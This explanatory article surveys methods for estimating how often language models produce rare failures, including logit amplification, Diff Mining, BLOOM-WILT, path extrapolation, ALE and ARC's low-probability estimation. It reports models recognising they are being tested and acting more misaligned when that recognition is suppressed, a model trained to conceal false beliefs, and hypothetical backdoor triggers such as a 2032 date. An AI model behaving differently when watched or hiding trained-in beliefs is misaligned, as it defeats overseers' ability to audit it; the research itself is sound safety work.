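One in 25 is four times the rate the finished model reached. Goodfire warns that amplification helps detect behaviours but doesn't measure their prevalence. The amplified rate depends on α, which the auditor chooses, so the auditor can't infer from that rate alone how often the target model fails.

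Anthropic used the method in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), comparing the model with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts described situations in which the model could benefit from misbehaving, for example by falsifying records. With amplification, more responses mentioned that the scenario looked like a test, and they often did so earlier. In one scenario, the ordinary response discussed the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified response included a remark that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model.

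Anthropic takes this as a hint that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may recognise tests even when its response doesn't mention them. Amplification also made the model blunter with users who stated incorrect facts. Anthropic thinks this bluntness comes from training against sycophancy, and suggests that too much such training could make a model rude. However, the ordinary model already remarked on being in a test in over 80% of its responses to 100 scenarios of this kind, so the exercise didn't show how well amplification finds a one-in-a-million behaviour.

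Amplified text can also contain traces of the training data that aren't behaviours. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, applied the same formula to models trained on documents full of invented facts. They gave the models openings such as "The" to continue, rather than questions to answer. This recovered specific invented details in 16 of 20 combinations of model and topic.

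The amplified texts also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a character that the language model that wrote the training documents had invented and reused across unrelated topics. She appeared in only 0.5% of the training documents about cake baking, but in 49% of the amplified texts on that topic. So something's frequency in amplified text isn't a reliable guide to its frequency in the training data either.

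To keep the text coherent, Brzozowski and colleagues allowed only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the trained model. This rule works well for recovering facts but would prevent a search from finding rare failures. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.99 and "Sure" one in a million, the rule removes "Sure" before amplification can make it more likely.

### Reading the change without sampling it

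Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the problem of coherence by generating no text at all. Their method works in three steps:

1. Run the models from before and after training on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits the training raised most.
3. Rank tokens by how many of these lists they appear in.

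If training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million at thousands of positions, sampling will probably never produce the token, but it could still appear near the top of this ranking. Amplified sampling can also miss it, because amplification strong enough to produce the token may make the text incoherent.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had 52 false beliefs about the reward models used in training and had been further trained to conceal them. The top-ranked tokens included some related to at least a third of these beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matches a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish. When they ran the comparison on multilingual text, they found words for colours, which match a belief about answers in Spanish.

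These matches are easier to see if you already have the list of beliefs. An auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to work out what the model does about chocolate. The team also counts "math" and "Tech" as matches, but these would help much less. Because the 52 beliefs cover many subjects, a few matches could be coincidences.

An auditor can use the ranking to choose which topics to ask about. In a separate test, a language model acting as the auditor saw the ranked tokens and could question both versions of a model. It identified the training topic better with tokens from Diff Mining than with tokens from an earlier method, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

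### Eliciting the behaviour in plausible text

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, need no second model. They build on BLOOM, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the target model's replies. WILT adds two things. It revises the user's messages in the light of earlier scores, and it tilts the target model's replies towards what the same model would write under a prompt asking for the behaviour:

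z = ln p(token | conversation) + β ln p(token | conversation, prompt asking for the behaviour)

A token scores highly only if it is plausible both with and without that prompt. A floor also removes any token whose probability under the ordinary model is too low.

The team tested four open models, each with about four billion parameters, on eight behaviours, including the harmless one of bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. With the same computing time, WILT got higher average scores than ordinary BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Qwen3.5-4B's average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% with BLOOM to 100% with WILT. These percentages are the judge's ratings of selected conversations, so they aren't failure rates.

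Despite the tilt, the ordinary model gave the tokens in these replies an average probability of 56%, compared with 51% for those in BLOOM's. Real users could plausibly receive such replies, so developers can learn more from them than from the strange text that heavy amplification produces.

But the floor limits what the method can find. On the paper's measure of the least likely token in a reply, WILT's replies scored about one in 8,000 and BLOOM's about one in five million. A floor that high would exclude a failure that depends on a single very unlikely token, such as "Sure" at one in a million.

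### Extending a line to the target model

Although the amplified rate says little by itself, the way the rate changes with the strength of the alteration can say a lot. Pernice and Aranguri used this idea in May 2026 in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. Their method, *logit path extrapolation*, needs a less safe variant of the target model and mixes the logits of the two:

z_α = α z_target + (1−α) z_variant

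At α = 0 the mixture is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the target model. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, once the rate is well below 1. The procedure is:

1. Start near the target model and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, sampling ten rollouts at each step, until at least half of them are failures.
2. Turn back towards the target model, sampling up to 100 rollouts at each step, until a step produces no failures.
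3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rates from the second step and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the failure rate is 20% at α = 0.5, 4% at 0.6 and 0.8% at 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of five with each step of 0.1, so extrapolating this trend gives 0.0064% at α = 1, or about one in 16,000. If the rate actually falls by a factor of six per step after 0.7, this estimate is 1.7 times too high. Such errors compound the further we extrapolate, so rarer failures are harder to estimate.

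There is good reason to expect a straight line for a single token, because mixing logits changes the log-odds between any two tokens by a constant amount per unit of α, and a rare token's log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal. No such rule applies to a whole class of long responses, and Pernice and Aranguri describe the line as an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

They tested path extrapolation on harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 rollouts, and the rest got none. Path extrapolation's estimates sorted the requests into these two groups as well as direct sampling's estimates did with up to 30 times as many rollouts.

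This test measures ranking, so it doesn't show how accurate the rates are. If every estimate had been 1,000 times too high, the ranking would have been the same. The estimates may also be too high, because the fit includes only steps with at least one failure. At a true rate of 0.5%, 100 rollouts contain a failure only 39% of the time, and in those cases the measured rate averages 1.3%. This raises the low end of the fitted line and makes its slope too shallow.

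Path extrapolation also sorted the requests better than importance sampling did. But importance sampling in that comparison used the less safe variant as its proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues apply to theirs.

The method can be useful beyond single prompts, because any pass-or-fail test can define a failure. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to a whole testing pipeline, for example to estimate how often an automated attacker would get a harmful answer over several turns.

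### One labelled batch instead of several

Path extrapolation requires labels at every step. Reichherzer and colleagues reduced this to one labelled batch in ALE (October 2026), which estimates failure rates before and after safety training. ALE stands for the method's three stages, Amplify, Locate and Estimate.

The first stage reverses the training. For a base model M and a version N with extra safety training, ALE samples from

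ln p_α = ln p_M + α(ln p_M − ln p_N) − ln Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. On this scale, the base model is at α = 0 and the safer version at α = −1. Positive values go past the base model, away from the safety training, so the failures that the training suppressed become common.

The second stage chooses an α without using labels. If α is too low, there are few failures, and if it is too high, nearly every rollout is a failure and the log rate flattens. To find the range in between where the log rate is linear, ALE samples about 128 rollouts at each of a range of α values and measures how far the amplified model has moved from the base model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be computed from token probabilities alone.

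The divergence can serve as a proxy for the failure rate because the two level off together. If the base model fails at rate q, and the amplified model always fails but in the same ways, the divergence is −ln q, or 9.2 for q = 0.0001. ALE uses the level at which the divergence flattens to convert the whole curve into estimated failure rates. These estimates are rough because amplification also changes which failures occur, so ALE uses them only to choose where to measure.

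In the third stage, the auditor samples a fresh batch of 1,024 rollouts at the chosen setting and labels them. In the test with two secret codes, the setting was α = 4.5 and one batch contained 124 failures, a rate of 12%. The same failures also supply the slope of the line, because the slope of a log failure rate equals the average slope of log-probability over sampled failures. ALE then extends the line to both models:

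P(β) = P(α*) × exp((β − α*) × slope)

Here α* is the chosen setting, and β is 0 for the base model and −1 for the safer one. If the slope were 1.5, the estimates would be about 0.00014 for the base model and 0.00003 for the safer one. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change them by factors of 2.5 and 3, respectively.

ALE also computes an importance-sampling estimate from the same batch as a cross-check. It does not extrapolate if more than half the batch fails, if there are fewer than two failures, or if the slope isn't positive.

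The team tested ALE on 41 targets, each pairing a version of Qwen3-8B with a coding task, with failure rates down to about 0.00001. For 37 of them, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate measured by counting failures directly. Some of the measured rates were imprecise, because the team included any target with at least five observed failures, and a count of five is compatible with a true rate between about a third and 2.3 times the measured rate.

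On the 29 targets that involved short expressions, ALE's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.36. Importance sampling with a labelled pilot did slightly better, at 1.19, but needed about 56,000 labels to ALE's 14,000. ALE also used 36,000 unlabelled rollouts, so the reduction is mostly in labels. With as many labels as ALE, fitting a line to four batches of 256 had a typical error of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE on the same targets.

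The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the choice of α. When the team raised α by 1 from the chosen value, only six of 35 extrapolated estimates came within a factor of three. Twenty-nine did when they lowered it by 2, though four targets got no estimate. An auditor who extrapolates should therefore accept fewer failures rather than make them as common as possible.

### When the amplified failures are different ones

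The other 12 targets were complete functions from a security benchmark, where failures can take several forms. For these, Reichherzer and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of the target model's failures whose form also appears among failures sampled from the altered model. The table compares some of ALE's estimates with direct counts as ratios, so a perfect estimate would be 1.

| Task and version of the model | Coverage | Extrapolated ÷ direct | Reweighted ÷ direct |
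|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, more training | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File conversion, 8 training steps | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File conversion, 9 training steps | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, less training | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, more training | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Key size, less training | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting works well when coverage is high, but its estimates can be wrong by orders of magnitude when coverage is low. In the first row, the reweighted estimate is about 77 times too low because the failures in the batch account for only about 1% of the target model's failures. In the second row, a single rare failure accounted for nearly all of the estimate and made it 11 times too high.

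The extrapolated rate was about five times too high for the encryption model with less training, even though coverage was 90%. The scan found no sufficiently straight stretch for this task, so ALE used a rougher rule instead and chose a setting where 30% of rollouts failed. The log rate was probably already flattening there, which made the line too shallow.

The line from that same batch also produced the good estimate in the first row, probably partly by luck. According to the reweighted estimates, the extra training made the amplified forms of failure about 3,000 times rarer. The overall failure rate fell only about 30-fold, because other forms remained. The line's estimate for the amplified forms was far too high, which happened to make up for the forms it left out. An auditor trying to explain the amplified failures would have been studying ones that the training had already nearly eliminated.

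Extrapolation can just as easily underestimate the behaviour's probability. Suppose failures take two forms, and each step away from the target model makes form A ten times more common but form B only twice as common.

| Steps from the target model | Form A | Form B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.00108 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00016 | 0.01016 |
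| 5 | 0.1 | 0.00032 | 0.10032 |

A line through the totals at steps 3 to 5 fits almost perfectly, but its prediction for the target model is about nine times too low. Form B makes up 91% of the target model's failures, yet there is a 73% chance that it doesn't appear among 100 failures sampled at step 5. A straight trend where failures are common is therefore weak evidence that the trend stays straight as far as the target model.

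Failures in the file-conversion task take two very different forms. The function has to read a file that may be malicious, and it usually fails by opening the file with an unsafe loader. But for the two versions in the table, all the failures counted directly used the safe loader and did not handle one kind of error. They still failed the benchmark's security test, so these rare failures were arguably the judge's mistakes.

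Stronger amplification can make coverage worse. In an experiment on 35 targets, Reichherzer and colleagues raised α above ALE's chosen setting and reweighted the failures. When they raised it by 2, all the estimates stayed within a factor of three of the direct counts, but when they raised it by 3, one was 283 times too low because the new batch didn't contain a response that had supplied 99% of the earlier estimate.

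Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. Measuring coverage requires a sample of the target model's own failures, so an auditor can't do it from the altered model alone.

### Do the two models fail for the same reasons?

A mismatch between the related model and the target model matters little if the auditor only wants to find possible failures, because the auditor can check each one on the target. But a mismatch can invalidate estimates of how often a behaviour occurs or explanations of what causes it.

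Skapars and Manino provide some evidence about the mismatch. They counted how many ordinary replies it took for the best one to score as high as a single tilted reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour, so the ordinary models could reach the same scores without tilting. But their high-scoring replies weren't the same as the tilted ones, and tilting hadn't made all high-scoring replies more likely to the same degree. The most extreme case took fewer than 1,000 replies, so we can learn little from this about failures that occur once in a million.

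The check that takes the least compute is to calculate the probability of each amplified failure under the target model. If the reweighted estimate is far below the extrapolated one, then either the line is wrong or most of the target model's failures take forms that are missing from the batch. The two encryption estimates in the table's first row differ by a factor of 100, which should worry any auditor. Agreement between the estimates is less informative. For the file-conversion model with nine training steps, they differ only threefold, yet both are far too low.

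The target model's own failures provide better evidence. At a rate of one in 10,000, collecting 20 of them takes about 200,000 rollouts, and the altered model is meant to avoid sampling on that scale. But an auditor can measure coverage on a few paraphrases of the prompt where the target model fails more often. Low coverage there would be a good reason to distrust the method on rarer failures. High coverage would be encouraging, but even if all 20 sampled failures matched forms found in the altered model, up to 14% of the target model's failures on those paraphrases could still take other forms.

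It also helps to check whether the same prompts tend to produce the behaviour in both models. Pernice and Aranguri's sorting test is evidence of this kind, since mixtures with the less safe variant predicted which requests the target model would eventually answer. But both models might be more likely to answer requests that look less harmful, which would lead to the same pattern even if they failed in different ways.

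Coverage compares only what the models write, and two models can write the same insecure line for different reasons. One may never have learned the secure function, while the other learned it but follows a misleading phrase in the prompt. To test for a shared cause, the auditor can delete the phrase and compute how much the log-odds of the same failure change in each model. If deleting it cuts the odds tenfold in the altered model but hardly changes them in the target model, an explanation based on the altered model doesn't apply to the target model. The test works even for failures the target model almost never produces.

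Several methods, including amplification, had suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. To test whether this recognition affects its behaviour, Anthropic researchers suppressed related internal representations in the model itself. Misaligned actions rose from none in 100 scenarios to as many as 8% or 9%, depending on the representation. Suppressing ten random representations caused no misaligned actions. This suggests that recognising tests affects how the model behaves, which amplified text alone could not have shown. However, suppressing a representation also alters the model and may have side effects.

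An auditor can also alter the target model in more than one way and compare the failures. Reversing the safety training brings out failures that the training suppressed, while steering or a different prompt may bring out others. Reichherzer and colleagues suggest that Angell and colleagues' steered proposals might produce failures that their own method rarely does. If a form of failure appears under one alteration and not another, the auditor can compute its probability under the target model to see whether the difference matters for the rate.

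## Can a rate be estimated without finding a single example?

Importance sampling, splitting and amplification all have to produce some failures before they can estimate how common failures are. If they produce none, they give an estimate of zero or no estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, thinks a rate could be estimated without a single example. A behaviour's probability depends on how the model computes its output, so an algorithm that captured the computation well enough could work out the probability.

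### Behaviour that no search will find

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function scrambles any text into a string of fixed length, here 256 bits. It is quick to compute, but no one knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string. Near misses don't help, because changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole output. Yet the probability of any chosen string is easy to estimate. The output behaves like a random draw from 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the probability is about 10⁻⁷⁷.

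Inputs that make a dangerous model misbehave could be hard to find for a similar reason. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. An auditor could change the dates on some newspaper articles and show them to the model, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomizing those details, for example by filling in the president's name from a long list. A few of the resulting articles might be convincing, even if the auditor can't tell which. Suppose three neurons each respond to one detail and the model misbehaves only when all three fire. An algorithm that found this structure could estimate how often they all fire without having an article that makes them do so.

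ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how many samples this could save. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find a case, but measuring the conditions separately takes about three million. This estimate would be rough because a million samples contain each condition only once on average. With 100 million samples per condition, the error in the product would be about 17%. The calculation is valid only if the conditions are independent.

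### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton built their benchmark to test how well such methods work on language models. They call the problem *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given property, over a given distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small for direct sampling. In the benchmark, the property is that a target token gets the highest logit.

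The three models have one, two and four layers and were trained on web text and code. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and most are gibberish, because a program draws the token at each position independently. Besides hexadecimal strings, the eight input distributions include jumbled English, jumbled Spanish, fragments of Python code and strings of capitals after "He screamed". Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and tested the finished versions on the other four, with similar results.

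For nearly every combination of model and distribution, the test used 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method could run the model roughly 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. With that many runs, direct sampling has a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million token at least once.

### Two ways to search for inputs

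Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* still draws each position independently, but makes helpful tokens more common:

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) × exp(s_i(x)/T)

Here p_i(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, s_i(x) is a score for how much x raises the target's logit there, and T sets the strength of the change. If T is 1 and one token scores 2.3 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises tenfold. The scores come from gradients:

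1. Set all the scores to zero, so that the first inputs come from the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 inputs and compute how the target's logit would respond to each possible token at each position.
3. Average these gradients and blend them into the scores, giving recent batches more weight.
4. Repeat for 256 batches, then average the reweighted estimates from all of them.

Because this method scores each token separately, it can miss combinations, such as a target that wins only when the last two tokens of the input match. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* scores the whole input x by the target's actual logit, M_t(x):

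q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T)

It samples from this distribution with a Markov chain. At each step, it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton ran 32 chains in parallel and discarded the first third of each.

### Recombining activations

The other two methods don't look for an input that produces the target. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton call this *activation extrapolation*. Their main version, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, uses the model's final activation, a list of 512 numbers from which it computes every logit:

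1. Run the model on n random inputs and save the final activation for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated with one another.
3. Find the point closest to the average activation at which the target token would win, and take the direction from the average to that point.
4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a part b containing everything else.
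5. Treat a and b as independent, pair every a with every b, and compute the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

Suppose the two parts, a and b, are single numbers and the target wins when they add up to at least 8. Among 1,000 samples, the largest a is 5 and the largest b is 4, but they come from different inputs. No input reaches 8, so direct sampling gives an estimate of zero. Recombining pairs every a with every b, which makes a million pairs. If only the pair of 5 and 4 reaches 8, the estimate is one in a million.

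With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect rates down to one in a billion. The program can count the winning combinations without checking each one, because for each b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval. It sorts the a's once and looks up how many lie inside each interval. It can also reuse the same 65,536 model runs for all 256 targets, whereas the input samplers need a new search for each.

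The method works best if a and b contribute about equally to the target's win. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent bell-shaped variables. For a target with a rate of one in a billion, their formulas imply that about 32,000 samples are enough if both variables matter equally, and about 100,000 if one matters twice as much as the other. If only one matters, recombining doesn't help, and it takes a billion samples.

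The method also needs a and b to be independent, but step 2 only makes them uncorrelated. Two uncorrelated quantities can still tend to take extreme values together, or never do so. More samples don't correct this. When Wu and Hilton went far beyond the normal budget, the estimates improved but levelled off while still less accurate than those from the input samplers. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

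The simple baseline, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each input, fits a bell curve to these gaps and estimates how often the gap would shrink to zero. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the probability is about three in ten million. The estimate is fragile because a standard deviation of 2.4 would make it about 50 times higher. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with four constants fitted to the known rates.

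### Scoring tiny estimates

Comparing these methods requires a score for how wrong an estimate is. Wu and Hilton use *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

loss = ratio − ln(ratio) − 1

The table shows the loss for a true rate of one in a million, alongside the squared error.

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
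| 0.0000001 (ten times too low) | 6.7 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.00001 (ten times too high) | 1.4 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0 | infinite | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |

An estimate of zero has a much smaller squared error than one that is ten times too high. The most common targets also dominate the average squared error. A 10% error on a rate of one in 100,000 adds a million times as much to the total as an estimate of zero for a rate of one in a billion, so a method could score well while giving no information about the rarest behaviours.

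The Itakura–Saito loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the best strategy is to report the average of the rates you consider possible. A natural alternative, the squared difference between the logarithms of the true rate and the estimate, is not proper. Suppose an auditor thinks a rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Reporting the average, about five in a million, minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. To minimise the expected squared difference in logarithms, the auditor would have to report one in ten million, which is 50 times lower.

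Because an estimate of zero has infinite loss, Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x to ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution, using the true rates of the other targets. This table gives the average losses after that adjustment. The last column gives the loss from using the best single guess for all targets, which represents direct sampling.

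| Layers | Independent tokens | Markov chain | Quadratic decomposition | Gaussian | Single guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 2.36 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 2.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.48 | 2.16 | 2.48 | 2.62 |

Both samplers beat the quadratic decomposition, which beat the Gaussian. The independent-token sampler got worse as the models got larger, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. But none of the methods was very accurate. An estimate nearly four times too low or about 11 times too high would have a loss of 1.5.

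The ranking of the methods also varied between distributions. The quadratic decomposition beat the Markov chain for all three models on jumbled Spanish, but it was barely better than a single guess for the four-layer model on hexadecimal strings.

### A different ranking in 2026

Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment because it uses the true rates, which a real auditor wouldn't know. They propose a family of proper scoring rules that remain finite when the estimate is zero. For a true rate p and an estimate a, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss* is

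∫ₚᵃ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Without ε, the loss is half the squared error when α is 0 and the Itakura–Saito loss when α is 2. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too high is penalized as much as one ten times too low. When averaging over targets, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by a power of p so that the same relative error counts about equally at every rate. They can also give the rarest targets extra weight.

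They also developed an estimator that applies splitting to activations instead of text. It fits a distribution to the activations from 65,536 random inputs. It then starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close the target's logit is to the highest other logit. Each round keeps the best 40%, copies them, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution. Reaching a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The final activations give the target the highest logit, but there may be no text that would produce them.

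The next table gives average losses with α = 1.5 and no adjustment based on the true rates. On this scale, a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3 and a hundredfold error gives a loss of about 16.

| Layers | Independent tokens | Markov chain | Quadratic decomposition | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |

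The quadratic decomposition now beats both input samplers. Part of its improvement comes from fixing a bug in the public code. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same part of the program but didn't expect them to matter. The samplers' losses are high mainly because they often return zero. With the settings used here, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million target has a loss of over 1,000.

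Which ranking is fairer depends on how an auditor would interpret a zero. The 2024 adjustment replaced each zero with a small number chosen using the true rates, which makes the samplers look better than they should. The 2026 score treats a zero as an estimate that the behaviour almost never happens. A sensible auditor would treat it as a failed search and use a rough guess instead, so the samplers are probably more useful than they appear in the second table.

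The choice of α also affects which activation method has the lower loss. At α = 2, where underestimates count for more, the quadratic decomposition has a loss of 8 on the one-layer model and activation splitting has a loss of 670. The decomposition usually overestimates, which this score penalises less, while splitting gives a few estimates that are far too low. An auditor looking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

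Some of the known rates are imprecise. A target with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. But activation splitting also did better than the decomposition on targets seen 50 to 200 times, where the known rates have a relative error of at most 14%. It did worse on the most common targets, those seen at least 2,000 times, in the two larger models. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long as the decomposition for each target.

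### When activations have heavy tails

Both activation methods depend on assumptions about extreme activations, which are rare in any sample. Hilton says his team first modelled the logits as Gaussian, but found that a curve fitted to typical values described the tails poorly. Real activations have *heavy tails*, meaning extreme values are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Parulekar and Liu argue that heavy tails can remain after the rescaling in the quadratic decomposition, so treating the parts as independent when recombining them distorts the estimate. In the benchmark, this mostly made the estimates too high, especially for the rarest targets.

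For their own method, Parulekar and Liu fitted a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. A value above 6 has a probability of one in a billion under a standard bell curve, but about one in 1,100 under the Student-t distribution they used. They tested this choice on 12 targets for hexadecimal strings. With a bell curve, 11 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one under their usual setting and none with even heavier tails. The choice made little difference for jumbled English or for one kind of Python fragment, so an auditor can't assume that a setting that works on one kind of input will work on another.

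The usual setting still treats the 512 directions as independent. A version that let extreme values occur together removed the one bad estimate, but one target is weak evidence that it works better.

Repeating the estimate wouldn't reveal these errors, because both activation methods produced nearly the same estimate each time for the same target, even when it was badly wrong. Across targets, the standard deviation of the error ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten for activation splitting and from 0.6 to 1.8 for the decomposition, depending on the model and distribution. An auditor interested in one behaviour could therefore get a consistent estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100.

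### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since turned to simpler networks, where it can prove how accurate an estimate is. Its guiding conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, it holds that if random sampling can estimate something, then a method that reasons from the structure of the network can estimate it at least as well. In the first version given by ARC, every type of network has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance ε:

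- the estimator takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what averaging 1/ε² random runs would achieve;
- the estimator is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but illustrates the idea with a network that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs someone has checked. A sampling method would estimate an average output of 1, assuming that the other inputs are similar. A mechanistic method given only a general argument for an average of 0 would count the 100 known outputs and use an average of 0 for the rest. It could estimate an overall average of 1 only with an explanation of why the output is always 1.

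The explanation is a string of data for the estimator to use, and may be as large as the network and as hard for a person to understand. The principle as first stated has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's revised version closes this loophole by requiring accurate answers, on average, to many randomly chosen questions about the network.

An explanation is also of little use if no one can find it. Hilton's example is a backdoor, which an estimator might not be able to find without being told where to look. A further version of the principle therefore has a second algorithm build the explanation while the network trains. This would require about as much computation again as the training itself, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

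Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough to measure rare behaviour. At a rate of one in a billion, 65,536 random runs have a typical error about 120 times the rate, so an estimator that always returned zero would match them. ARC hopes that a method which matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

The best evidence so far comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. The algorithm tracks *cumulants*, statistics that include the averages and covariances of the activations and measures of how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's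 cumulants from the previous layer's, without running any inputs through the network.

In one test, the algorithm estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Its relative error was under 30% even for probabilities around two in a million, where direct sampling would need roughly six million runs for the same accuracy. It beat every other method tested for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

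These networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. When Wu and colleagues estimated average outputs instead, the algorithm's advantage over sampling shrank as the networks got deeper, and at eight layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The guarantees also cover only random weights. Training adds structure that the algorithm doesn't account for, which the team leaves to future work. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to other random problems, such as random logic puzzles.

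### Does this apply to real models?

The benchmark's behaviours are single tokens, which a developer could block, so they are very different from a chatbot giving out dangerous instructions. Wu and Hilton reply that the property can be any test a computer can run, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in the code the model has written. This makes the definition of the problem very general, but it also makes the problem harder, because a method that deduces the rate would have to analyse GPT-4 as well as the model, while sampling only requires running GPT-4.

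The reliance on independent input tokens is a less serious concern than model size. The independent-token sampler needs them, but the quadratic decomposition and the Gaussian baseline don't, so an auditor could already try those two on realistic prompts. Nobody has shown that the results hold beyond four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that their findings are untested at modern scale.

In an essay also called *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher doubts that the approach can ever handle long responses. The essay's example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless ways, and the researcher can't see how anyone could reliably add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the total also depends on what it finds. When an audience member raised a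 similar concern, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle long interactions and outside tools, and called this "scarily ambitious".

Another objection is that some of the necessary information isn't in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two in every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so even a perfect understanding of the network wouldn't reveal it.

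According to the essay, ARC replies that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model "knows". If the weights encode a correlation between unkindness and untruth, the method should use it; otherwise, ARC accepts the error. The author finds this reasonable but points out that it gives up on predicting how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur in use. The author also spent a year at ARC and could not work out exactly what "knows" means here. In this example, though, a developer with a large log of prompts could measure the correlation directly by running a classifier for each property, which would take much less computation than generating responses.

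The essay also describes a trigger that almost no input distribution would contain. A model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that no one has publicly factored. An auditor who doesn't know the factors can't write the prompt, and has almost no chance of finding them by trying random numbers. Hilton suggests that an auditor might define such inputs indirectly, for example as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", and have the estimator work from that definition. None of the methods tested so far can do this.

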